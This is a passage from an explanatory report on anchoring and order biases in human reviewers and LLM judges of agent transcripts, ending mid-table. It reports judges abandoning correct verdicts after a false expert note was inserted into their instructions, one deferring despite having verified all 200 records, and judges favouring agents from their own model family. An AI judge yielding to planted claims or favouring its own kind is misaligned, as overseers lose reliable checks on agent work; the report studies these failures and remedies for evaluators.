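Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall as an explanation for anchoring in 1997. On their account, seeing the score of 2 makes the reviewer ask whether the transcript could be that bad. She then recalls the agent's curt reply and slow lookup more easily than its good turns, and bases her score on what she remembers.

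Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the scale. On this account, a reviewer who would otherwise have given a transcript a 4 gives it a 3 after seeing a score of 2, because 4 now seems like a high number, even though her opinion of the transcript is the same.

If selective recall is the right explanation, the anchor will change the list of faults she writes down as well as her score, but if only her use of the scale has shifted, the error will affect just the score.

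Recent experiments disagree about whether anchoring happens because people stop adjusting away from the anchor too early. If it does, giving people less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and couldn't confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchoring grew when people had to keep something else in mind. Its results fitted the adjustment explanation better than selective recall, which was already in doubt because another group had failed to replicate one of its key findings in 2019.

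### How well anchoring replicates

The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026) pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 on a measure very close to Cohen's d. At that size, the average person who has seen a high number gives a higher estimate than about 80% of those who have seen a low one. The average stayed large after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

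It also hides large differences between studies. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, came from a different kind of measurement, or was just present in the surroundings. The wheel-of-fortune experiment used a random number, so it is a poor guide to the typical case. An earlier score for the same transcript on the same scale has none of these features, so it should be among the stronger anchors.

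Research on prices also gives reason for caution. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. They note that early studies found strong, consistent anchoring, while later ones found weaker, less consistent effects.

Anchoring is hard to avoid by choosing reviewers who resist it. Röseler (2024) found that most tasks for measuring a person's susceptibility to anchoring have very low reliability, so someone who looks resistant on one test may not on the next.

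### When an earlier score deserves some weight

A number from a wheel contains no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. But if a colleague read the transcript carefully, her score is evidence about its quality, and a sensible reviewer would give it some weight.

How much weight it deserves depends on who makes the larger errors. If the errors are independent and neither scorer is systematically harsh or lenient, the best weight for the earlier score is

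weight = v_own ÷ (v_own + v_earlier),

where each v is the average squared error of that scorer. Suppose the reviewer's typical error is one point and a cheap screening model's is two. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the model's score deserves a weight of one fifth. If she would give the transcript a 5 by herself and the model gave it a 2, the best combined score is 4.4. Giving it a 3 would be anchoring in the bad sense, even though the earlier score was informative.

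Giving an earlier score the right weight can still cause trouble if someone wants a second opinion. Suppose two equally good reviewers score a transcript, and a manager averages their scores, thinking this counts their judgments equally. If the second reviewer has already moved halfway to the first one's score, the average gives the first reviewer's judgment 75% of the weight.

Anchoring can also hide the faults of a model judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with those of three people who hadn't seen them. The judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.16 points higher. If the people had seen the judge's scores first, anchoring would probably have narrowed both gaps and made the judge look better than it was.

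### People rating chatbots and reviewing papers

In the human experiment closest to transcript review, 77 crowdworkers rated chatbot replies to 50 short conversations for readability and coherence (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020, *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*). Roughly half the workers also saw a reference reply from the original conversation with a value of 100 beside it. The chatbot replies were short, and the chatbots are now very old.

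Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings. When workers rated readability and coherence on one screen, the average was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. On separate screens, the averages were 69.0 and 61.3. The difference was larger for readability than for coherence.

Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but say they can't tell whether the number or the reference text caused it. There is also a more innocent explanation, because the workers could use any numbers they liked, with no fixed top or bottom. On such a scale, workers who are told that a reply is worth 100 learn what units to use, and those who aren't told may reasonably choose smaller numbers. A fixed scale from 1 to 5 with every level defined would make this explanation less plausible.

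The reference also made workers agree more in three of the four comparisons. Agreement on coherence with separate screens rose from 0.15 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Higher agreement may reflect better judgments if the reference helped workers understand the question, but an arbitrary anchor can also increase agreement by pulling everyone towards the same number, without making anyone more accurate.

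A randomized trial of peer review found no sign that reviewers anchored on their own first scores. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 computer science researchers to review an invented paper. The control group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method clearly beat the baseline. The other group saw the animation frozen on a frame where the method had almost no advantage. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed the frozen graph on a technical error, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

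The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, with ties split evenly. This chance fell from 64% before the correction to 49% after it for the quality of the paper's evaluation, and from 59% to 50% for the overall score. Since 50% means no difference between the groups, reviewers seem to have revised as far as they should.

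The trial is too small to rule out some anchoring, though. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on these percentages is around 11 points. The result for the evaluation score therefore rules out the possibility that reviewers ignored the correction, but they may have made only three quarters of the necessary change. Even complete anchoring would be hard to rule out for the overall score, because it had moved so little to begin with.

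The reviewers could also easily abandon their first score, since a broken graph wasn't their fault. Other people's scores may be harder to ignore. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed a score after seeing scores from invented fellow reviewers. But another trial, at a large conference, found no evidence that reviewers follow the first opinion in a discussion.

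Few experiments seem to have directly studied people who see an AI's verdict before reviewing AI output. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues, without testing it, that seeing the verdict first anchors people and that reviewers under time pressure tend to approve whatever the machine proposed.

### Eight model judges and a random earlier score

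Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on model judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They studied a common workflow in which a judge scores a text, the text is revised if the score is too low, and the judge scores it again. The old score often stays in the prompt.

The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three versions of the prompt:

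- The first gave only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The second added that the text was a revision.
- The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 up to 3.99.

The prompt presented the prior score as real, but the texts never changed, so the score had nothing to do with their quality. Each judge scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

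The table compares the third prompt with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's d | Change in share passed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
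| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, and their drops were larger than the choice of texts could easily explain, although two were tiny. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher pass rate, but the increase was within the margin of error.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the most points, but Llama-3.2-3B had the largest d because its scores varied so little that a quarter of a point was a big shift. For an operator, the pass rate matters more than either measure. A small drop can make many texts fail if a judge's scores are just above 4, but it will hardly change the judge's decisions if they are well above or below 4.

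The drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, stories and factual answers, and 0.05 for code reviews. Temperature made little difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether scores fell because they were already near the top of the scale and could not rise much. Scores still fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average between 3 and 4.5.

### Pulled towards the number, or just stricter?

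All the random scores were below the pass mark, because only texts that fail are judged again in this workflow. The scores may therefore have dropped because the judge moved towards the number it saw, which is anchoring, or because it is stricter with any text that has failed before. Showing the judge a prior score of 4.8 would distinguish the two explanations, since only anchoring should raise the score of a text that would otherwise get 4.2.

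If a prior score acts as an anchor, a score of 1.0 should lower the judge's rating more than a score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested both values, and two in between, on a few individual texts.

GPT-4.1 gave one story an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when told that the story was a revision, and 4.36 when shown a prior score. The probability of a score beginning with 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whichever prior score the model saw. The researchers describe this as a threshold-like response that depends on whether the metadata is present, not on its value. But scores of 4.1 and 4.9 both begin with 4, so the first digit can't show smaller changes.

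On a summary about relativity, the same model's scores did vary with the prior score it was shown. Its average fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when the prompt included a prior score, and each extra point of prior score raised the new score by 0.27. The four prior scores averaged 2.48, so a judge that put 27% of its weight on the prior score and 73% on its own reading would have averaged 3.77, close to the observed 3.82. On this text, GPT-4.1 behaved much like a reviewer who gives an earlier score some weight, but less than their own judgment. It isn't clear which pattern is more common, because detailed results are available for so few texts.

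The third prompt also adds more than a score, since "Attempt: 4" might suggest a troubled piece of work on its own. The researchers point out that they would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number to isolate the score's effect. Their texts were also short, and their strongest judges date from 2025.

### Human-labelled data from a live system

Kapetanovic and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 a task with right answers. A company's classifier, a small Llama model, had labelled 441 messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. People had labelled the campaigns too, and the classifier's labels matched theirs in 219 cases.

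With the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly labeled 21.6% of the 222 campaigns that the classifier got wrong. That fell to 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. When the prompt said only that this was a second look, the rate was 23.0%, so framing the task as a revision can't explain the drop here.

For the 219 campaigns that the classifier labelled correctly, the researchers replaced its label with a wrong one and showed that to GPT-4.1. The model's accuracy on these campaigns fell from 76.3% with the plain prompt to 68.5%. Of the 167 campaigns it had labelled correctly with the plain prompt, it changed 17 to the wrong label it was shown.

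Both tests show that a wrong label does harm, but neither shows what would happen in ordinary use, where the classifier's label is right about half the time. Without seeing any label, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the first group and 167 of the second, or 215 out of 441 (48.8%), slightly below the classifier's 49.7%. When the two disagreed, the classifier was right 52 times and GPT-4.1 48 times, so giving the earlier label some weight would have been reasonable. Showing the real labels might have lowered overall accuracy little or not at all, but it would still have defeated the purpose of the second look, which was to catch the classifier's mistakes.

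A judge that sees a label may agree poorly with people for reasons other than anchoring. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) infers anchoring from poor agreement in models that score whether two records describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the label, the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for non-matching pairs. But the human scores averaged 9.8 for matching pairs and about 1.9 for non-matching pairs. If people give nearly every matching pair the top score, their scores vary very little, and the correlation will be low even without anchoring.

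### A false expert note and a judge that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges are harder to mislead when they can inspect the evidence themselves. It used full agent transcripts, which makes it the most relevant experiment for long records. The judges could also run code, query databases, open files or search the web to check what the agent had done.

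Each judge first ruled three times on whether the agent had completed its task, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence in the judge's instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The correct verdicts came from automatic checks.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
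|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. The rate at which judges gave up correct verdicts also varied a lot by task. Qwen3-235B gave up 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on one set of database tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up only 10 of 393 on a large set of coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also produced the coding runs, so it may have kept its verdicts because the work resembled its own.

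In one run, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge found all 200 records in place and passed the run. With the note, it made similar checks and found the same 200 records, but failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

A panel of three models compared the judges' work with and without the note and classified the harmful changes. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then gave it up. In the rest, the judge invented a reason for the new verdict or stopped looking too early. The smaller judges invented reasons and stopped early more often.

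The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. The extra checking may not have caused this, because the judges chose how long to investigate. They may have taken more steps on difficult cases, where a note would have more influence anyway.

The judges had reason to give the note some weight, since they had no way of knowing it was false and a confident expert deserves some attention. Every judge also gave up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, so the evidence still affected their verdicts. About a third of the corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped the first time. In one case, a judge found an archived copy of a blocked web page, which showed that the agent's claim was false.

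The notes were also much less accurate than a real expert's would be. Each one contradicted the judge's own verdict, and the judges were right about three quarters of the time, so about three quarters of the notes were false. Based on the counts in the table, an expert's notes would raise the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 only if they were right more than roughly 66% of the time, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 only if they were right more than roughly 49% of the time. These estimates assume that the expert's errors are unrelated to the judge's and that a note which agrees with the judge changes nothing.

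This defence doesn't apply to the 200 records. Once a judge has counted them, a stranger's opinion that the copy failed should have almost no effect on the verdict. A much weaker note, from someone who admitted to only skimming the run, also overturned about 8% of correct verdicts. Some of those changes may be noise, because the majority of three verdicts can change when the judging is repeated, even without a note.

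In a separate test, Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and mark which types of error each contained. They included a note claiming that the run contained every type, and varied the note's wording. The table shows what share of the remaining error types the judge added because of the note.

| Source of the claim | Share of remaining error types added |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 80% |
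| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source given | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier model judge | 38% |

Stronger wording had more effect on the judge, which is sensible. "Definitely" had almost three times the effect of "might", and asking the judge to check for errors had much less effect than asserting that they were there. But the judge gave unsupported claims too much weight, since a claim with no source persuaded it to add most of the error types it had left unmarked.

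On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success. On file tasks, for example, the rates were 50% and 18%. If the same is true of the shop's support transcripts, a mistaken "fail" in the log would be more likely to mislead a judge than the mistaken "pass" on the unchecked refund. The result also suggests that the low scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study may have moved judges more than high scores would have.

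### Does an early impression work as an anchor?

A reviewer can anchor on her own early impression, even if nobody has shown her a score. After four turns of a transcript, she may already think of it as "about a 4" and adjust from that score as she reads the rest.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect in arithmetic. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product, written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for one group and in ascending order for the other. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the result, which was larger when the sequence began with 8.

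An impression that a reviewer forms partway through a transcript deserves less weight than a colleague's score, because it adds no evidence beyond the turns it came from. If she counts both the impression and those turns, she counts the same evidence twice.

The evidence that people anchor this way when judging transcripts is weak. An early anchor should make early turns count for more, yet people who update their judgment as they go usually give more weight to later evidence when it conflicts. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial readily abandoned a written score. The students had five seconds, while a transcript reviewer has 20 minutes and can scroll back. Model judges may be more vulnerable, since most of those in *DERELAB* kept their prior beliefs. But when GPT-4o rated guilt twice in the Polish criminal cases, its first rating didn't anchor the second.

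If a judge gives extra weight to early turns, that doesn't prove an early impression acted as an anchor, because the judge may have read those turns more attentively. A better test can be adapted from the frozen graph. Suppose one group's page fails to display the agent's eligibility check at turn 3, so the refund at turn 4 appears to break the rules. At turn 8, a message apologises for the display error and shows the missing line. A second group sees the complete transcript from the start. Both groups have the same facts by the end, so if the first group still gives lower scores, their early impression has persisted despite the correction.

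Half of each group should also write down a score at turn 6. If the gap appears only among those readers, writing the number down causes it, and the shop could avoid it by not asking for scores partway through. If the gap appears in both halves, the early impression is enough to anchor readers without a written score. Detecting a remaining gap of d = 0.3 with 80% probability would take about 175 readers in each group being compared, more than three times as many as in the peer review trial.

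When the judge is a model, the experimenter can edit the score it has recorded, just as they can edit earlier verdicts in a queue. If the model writes a 4 after six turns, changing it to a 2 before the model reads on would show whether seeing a lower number lowers the final score. Changing the 4 to a 5 would supply the high anchor that Kapetanovic and colleagues left out.

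## Changing what the judge sees

An operator can edit a judge's prompt to detect a bias or to remove one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice on position bias: judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict, telling the judge to ignore the order, using several judges with different orders, and requiring a written rationale before the verdict. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, and others for carry-over and anchoring, with mixed results.

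### Judging both orders

If a judge favours one position, showing it two transcripts in both orders gives each transcript that advantage once, but doesn't remove the bias. This can be modelled as logit P(A wins) = d + b·o, where d is the quality gap between transcripts A and B, b is the strength of the position bias, and o is the order in which they appear. If A is slightly better than B, d might be 0.2.

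| | b = 0 | b = 0.6 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning when first | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| A's chance of winning when second | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Same winner in both orders | 50% | 46% | 21% |
| A's share of those consistent wins | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The average exceeds one half exactly when A wins more often from the first slot than B does. Under this model, that happens whenever d is positive, however strong the order bias is. Averaging therefore preserves the direction of the preference, but A's lead over an even split shrinks from 5.0 percentage points without order bias to 4.6 at b = 0.6 and 2.1 at b = 2. If every pair had this quality gap, an operator would need about 9% more pairs to detect it at b = 0.6 than without order bias, and 2.4 times as many at b = 2.

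Real judges cover this range. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates order terms of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when they compare summaries. A negative term means the judge favours the second slot, which is as harmful as favouring the first slot by the same amount. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one pair.

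Newer judge models still need to see each pair in both orders. In *CodeHOI* (2026), models compared computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20% of preferences, depending on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate, although some of those changes may be random.

*AgentLens* (2026) tried the swap on runs by coding agents, which are much closer to the shop's transcripts. The judge scored how far the second agent was ahead, so reversing the order should only have reversed the sign of the score. Two checks of average scores found order effects to be secondary, though flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also judged the same runs by agents built on those two models, and they named different winners in 23% of comparisons. Judging both orders can't correct these disagreements between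 judges. In 18% of comparisons each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other family.

Judging a pair in both orders doubles the tokens the judge reads, from 40,000 to 80,000 for two transcripts of 20,000 tokens each. An operator who only wants the overall win rate between two agents can avoid this by judging each pair once and putting the new agent first in exactly half of the pairs. Operators can also reserve the second judgment for close pairs, where *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found most of the position bias. But this requires knowing which pairs are close, and Menon's experiment showed that order can matter even when the transcripts' separate scores are far apart.

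### What to do when the two verdicts conflict

The same verdicts can give very different accuracy figures, depending on how the operator scores conflicts, where the judge's choice changes with the order. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges had to pick the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. Averaging the two orders gives 77%. Counting conflicts as ties gives 60% right, 5% wrong and 35% tied. *FormalRewardBench* reports 60% because it gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders.

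Position bias greatly lowers a judge's score under that strict rule. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model built to prove theorems, found the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Its average is 52%, about the same as guessing, but its strict score is 9.4%, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. Strict credit is therefore useful for testing whether a judge is fit for use, but it is a poor estimate of the judge's ability.

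Counting conflicting verdicts as ties leaves only the pairs with the same winner in both orders. Among these, the odds on A are e^(d+b) × e^(d−b) = e^(2d), so the order term cancels and A's share stays at 60% across the table above. Zarei and colleagues also found that consistent verdicts rarely contradicted each other. Among sets of three summaries in which every pair had a consistent winner, at most 1.7% contained a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But in the settings with the most position bias, only 117 to 161 of 800 sets had a consistent winner for every pair.

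Much of the data can also be lost to ties. *WARP* (2026) reports tie rates of 46% to 71% for three judges after counting conflicts as ties. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean stronger position bias, although *WARP* interprets it that way. In the table, half the pairs conflict even at b = 0, because the judge's preference is weak and its verdicts are partly random.

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of longer chats and counted a choice as correct only if it was right in both orders. Each item was a conversation with at least four user messages and two candidate final replies. GPT-4o first analysed the purpose of each message, such as asking a question or giving feedback, and then chose a reply. Across four data sets, it was correct on 60% to 77% of items and inconsistent between orders on 10.5% to 16.3%.

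The researchers then passed each conflict to a second prompt and, if needed, a third. This raised the strict score by about 4 to 7 percentage points. But any tie-breaker would raise that score, even a coin flip, because an unresolved conflict scores zero and a guess is sometimes right. If conflicts count as half right, the change is only between −1 and +2 points. On one data set, the extra prompts resolved more conflicts incorrectly than correctly.

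In a second paper, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared remedies on 400 pairs of answers that people had also judged. Swapping the order of the answers and recording a tie when the two verdicts conflicted raised agreement with people by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That gain wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and none of the other four judges improved significantly. People had also called some pairs ties, so some of the gain may come from answering "tie" more often. Adding criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning to the swap raised agreement more, by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

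Soumik also tested for position bias by showing each judge two identical answers and letting it call a tie. A judge can pass this test by noticing that the texts are the same, even if it strongly favours one position when they differ. The test therefore doesn't establish Soumik's conclusion that position bias is now negligible, which would make swapping the order of the answers pointless.

Zarei and colleagues tested a similar combination, allowing judges to answer "equal" and requiring a written assessment of each criterion. Together, these changes cut total order disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. Their measure counts it as agreement when a judge calls a pair equal in both orders, so part of the drop may come from judges declining to choose.

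### Shuffling the rubric

A judge that scores one transcript at a time can still favour a score because of its position in the list of possible scores. Listing the scores in several orders and averaging the results is the equivalent of swapping the order of two transcripts in a comparison. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten repeats of the usual order on two data sets with human scores.

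Balanced orders matched human scores better than repeats of the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, and the largest gain in correlation was 0.083. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, so there is little need to balance the orders carefully.

Removing position bias may explain only part of this. The judges ran at temperature 0, so repeating the same prompt usually gives nearly the same answer. Using ten different prompts also averages out other quirks of wording and layout. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias, improved slightly on one data set.

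### Fresh contexts and mixed batches

To prevent carry-over between transcripts, Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item. This removes the effect entirely, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate, because a fresh judge can be too strict, as GPT-4.1 Nano seemed to be with code. An operator can address this by putting the same few judged examples in every prompt, though the examples may still shift the verdicts.

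Judging long transcripts costs less with a fresh context for each one than in a single session. Temkit describes fresh contexts as the expensive choice, which can be true for short items with long instructions. In a single session, the judge's prompt for transcript 23 also contains the previous 22, so judging forty transcripts of 20,000 tokens each takes 16.4 million tokens of input, compared with 0.8 million in fresh contexts. Even if the service charged a tenth of the normal price for text it had already processed, the single session would cost about three times as much.

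If an operator must use one session, Temkit suggests mixing items that should pass with items that should fail. The three models that judged 21 items sorted from good to bad also judged them in a mixed order, and in that order "no" answers did not become more common towards the end. A judge with no memory of earlier items would show the same difference, because the items got steadily worse only in the sorted order.

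Measured against fresh verdicts, the mixed batches did worse than the sorted ones. Their average bias score was −0.116, compared with −0.015 for the sorted batches, where shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Temkit calls the bias that remained in the mixed batches a drift towards "no". But if the score uses the same formula as the one for balanced histories, it means about 12 percentage points more "yes" answers, similar to the 10-point rise after those histories.

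Mixing also requires knowing roughly which items will fail. The shop has one faulty transcript in 40 and doesn't know which, so it would have to add old transcripts with known faults and pay to judge them again.

### Queues for human reviewers

Human reviewers can't forget the transcripts they have already read, so a manager has to address order effects through the order of the queue. Suppose a transcript loses half a point after an excellent one and gains half a point after a poor one. Averaging three reviewers' scores doesn't help if they all read the queue in the same order, but if each gets a separate random order, the typical error in the average falls from 0.50 to 0.29 points, or to 0.14 with 12 reviewers.

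With one reviewer, a random order spreads the errors across the queue but doesn't remove them from individual transcripts. This is enough to compare two versions of the support agent, because neither version's transcripts will systematically follow better ones. It doesn't help the reviewer decide whether transcript 23 should pass. The Chinese exam essays were already in random order, and raters' scores still tended to follow their previous scores.

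Counterbalancing uses planned orders instead. If one reviewer reads from 1 to 40 and another from 40 to 1, every transcript has the same average position. If both reviewers grow stricter at the same steady rate, every transcript's average score drops by the same amount. Contrast effects can remain, because transcript 23 follows 22 for one reviewer and 24 for the other, and both neighbours may be excellent. Making every transcript follow every other one exactly once takes 40 orders, or more than 500 hours of reading at 20 minutes a transcript.

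### Hiding scores and asking once

An earlier score can't anchor a judge who never sees it. Kapetanovic and colleagues say the direct safeguard is to leave out irrelevant evaluation data. Their results support this, since GPT-4.1 corrected nearly twice as many of the classifier's errors when it didn't see the classifier's label. In a support log, the operator should remove the automatic grader's mark, the attempt number and any reviewer's notes. The agent's own claim that everything went well has to stay, because it is part of what the judge is evaluating.

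Hiding an accurate earlier score from a reviewer withholds useful information, but only temporarily. She can record her own score, look at the earlier one, and then record any change separately. The main drawback is the extra time this takes her, because finding faults unaided probably takes longer than checking a model's list.

Another remedy is not to ask reviewers for interim scores. Bessis and colleagues found that, in criminal cases, leaving out the rating halfway through roughly halved the gap between the two evidence orders for people and narrowed it for both models. This is one of the few remedies with evidence from both people and models on the same material, and it takes no extra work. It won't suit every task, since a judge who has to locate a fault may need to assess each step.

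### Warnings, reasoning and personas

Kapetanovic and colleagues left the score in the prompt and told GPT-4.1 to ignore it when judging the summary about relativity. They also tried requiring the model to analyze each criterion separately before giving its own score.

| Added instruction | Average without a prior score | Average with one | Drop | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 | – |
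| Analyse each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 18% |
| Disregard prior scores and attempts | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 | 6% |

Neither instruction reduced the drop, and the step-by-step analysis made it larger. The warning did stop higher prior scores from raising the new score. But the judge still marked the summary down whenever a prior score was present, perhaps because the score identified the summary as work that had already failed.

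The warning worked better on the company's messaging campaigns. When GPT-4.1 saw a wrong label in place of the classifier's correct one, its accuracy stayed at 74% with the warning, but fell by 8 points with the plain prompt and from 68% to 63% with step-by-step analysis. The warning was less successful on campaigns the classifier had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 30% of them when it saw no label and 23% when it saw the wrong one, although 23% was still twice the rate without the warning.

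Bessis and colleagues tested three rewrites of the instructions in the criminal cases, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order gap by 0.32 points, from about 1.5, but didn't reliably change GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating roughly doubled GPT-5.2's gap, adding 0.39 points, but didn't reliably change GPT-4o's. The legal expert instruction didn't reliably change either model's gap. All the prompts asked for only a number, so the experiment didn't test the effect of writing out reasoning before the verdict.

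Written reasoning can still improve a judge in other ways. In Soumik's comparison, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points without any swap, but that doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to order. Ramnath and colleagues reminded their judges in every prompt not to be influenced by position, and the judges still gave the conflicting verdicts described above.

Lowering the judge's temperature is no substitute for changing what it sees. Bessis and colleagues got nearly the same pattern of ratings at a temperature of 0.2 as at 1. In one small test, Temkit found larger shifts at 0.3 and 0.7 than at 1, though the differences could be due to chance.

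Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried giving the judge a personality to reduce the contrast that models show when they rate passages in a batch. They wrote ten personas, one high and one low for each of five standard personality traits, and tested them on three older models. For each model, they counted how many of eight set-ups showed less contrast with the persona than with the ordinary prompt.

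The high-agreeableness persona reduced contrast in all eight set-ups with each Llama model, but in none with GPT-3.5. Low conscientiousness and low neuroticism tied for the most reductions overall. Across all personas and models, contrast fell in 136 of 240 cases (57%), but meaningless changes to the prompt might be expected to reduce it in about half. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and a careless judge that gives every passage a similar score would also show very little contrast.

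Instructions have a poor record with people too. Training didn't remove recency in the 1993 belief-updating experiments.

### Judging a transcript in pieces

Splitting a transcript can put early and late faults in the same position. If a judge reads a 16-turn chat as four separate pieces of four turns, turns 4 and 16 each end a piece, so the wrong opening hours appear in the same place in both versions. The shorter prompts should also help judges that lose track of long ones.

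The results then have to be combined into one verdict. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method that compares snippets from two conversations and picks the conversation that wins more of them. That seems reasonable for judging how well a conversation went overall, but it works badly for the unchecked refund, because an agent that wrongly pays the refund in one snippet and is more courteous in the other three wins by three to one.

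When checking for rule-breaking, the operator could instead fail the whole transcript if any piece fails, but false alarms then add up. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of sound pieces, and its errors are independent, it will fail 19% of sound transcripts cut into four pieces and 56% of those cut into 16. In the shop's queue, a 56% rate means about 22 false alarms.

Splitting also hides faults that lie between turns, such as an agent acting on an outdated proposal when no single turn shows that the proposal is out of date. The judge in the study by Zhang and colleagues already tended to miss faults of this kind. A simple text-matching rule might find some of the faults that the judge could handle, such as an invented statistic, so splitting risks hiding the faults that most need a judge.

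Overlapping pieces help if the related turns are close together. Giving the judge all the earlier turns with each new one, as in *Counsel*, restores the missing context, but it brings back long prompts and costs more, since the judge reads 136 turns in total for a 16-turn chat instead of 16. The human evidence doesn't favour scoring by pieces either. In the chatbot study by Smith and colleagues, ratings of whole conversations separated the better bot from the others more clearly than marks on individual turns did.

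### The remedies compared

A dash means that none of the studies described here tested the remedy in that group.

| Remedy | Effect addressed | Evidence in humans | Evidence in models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
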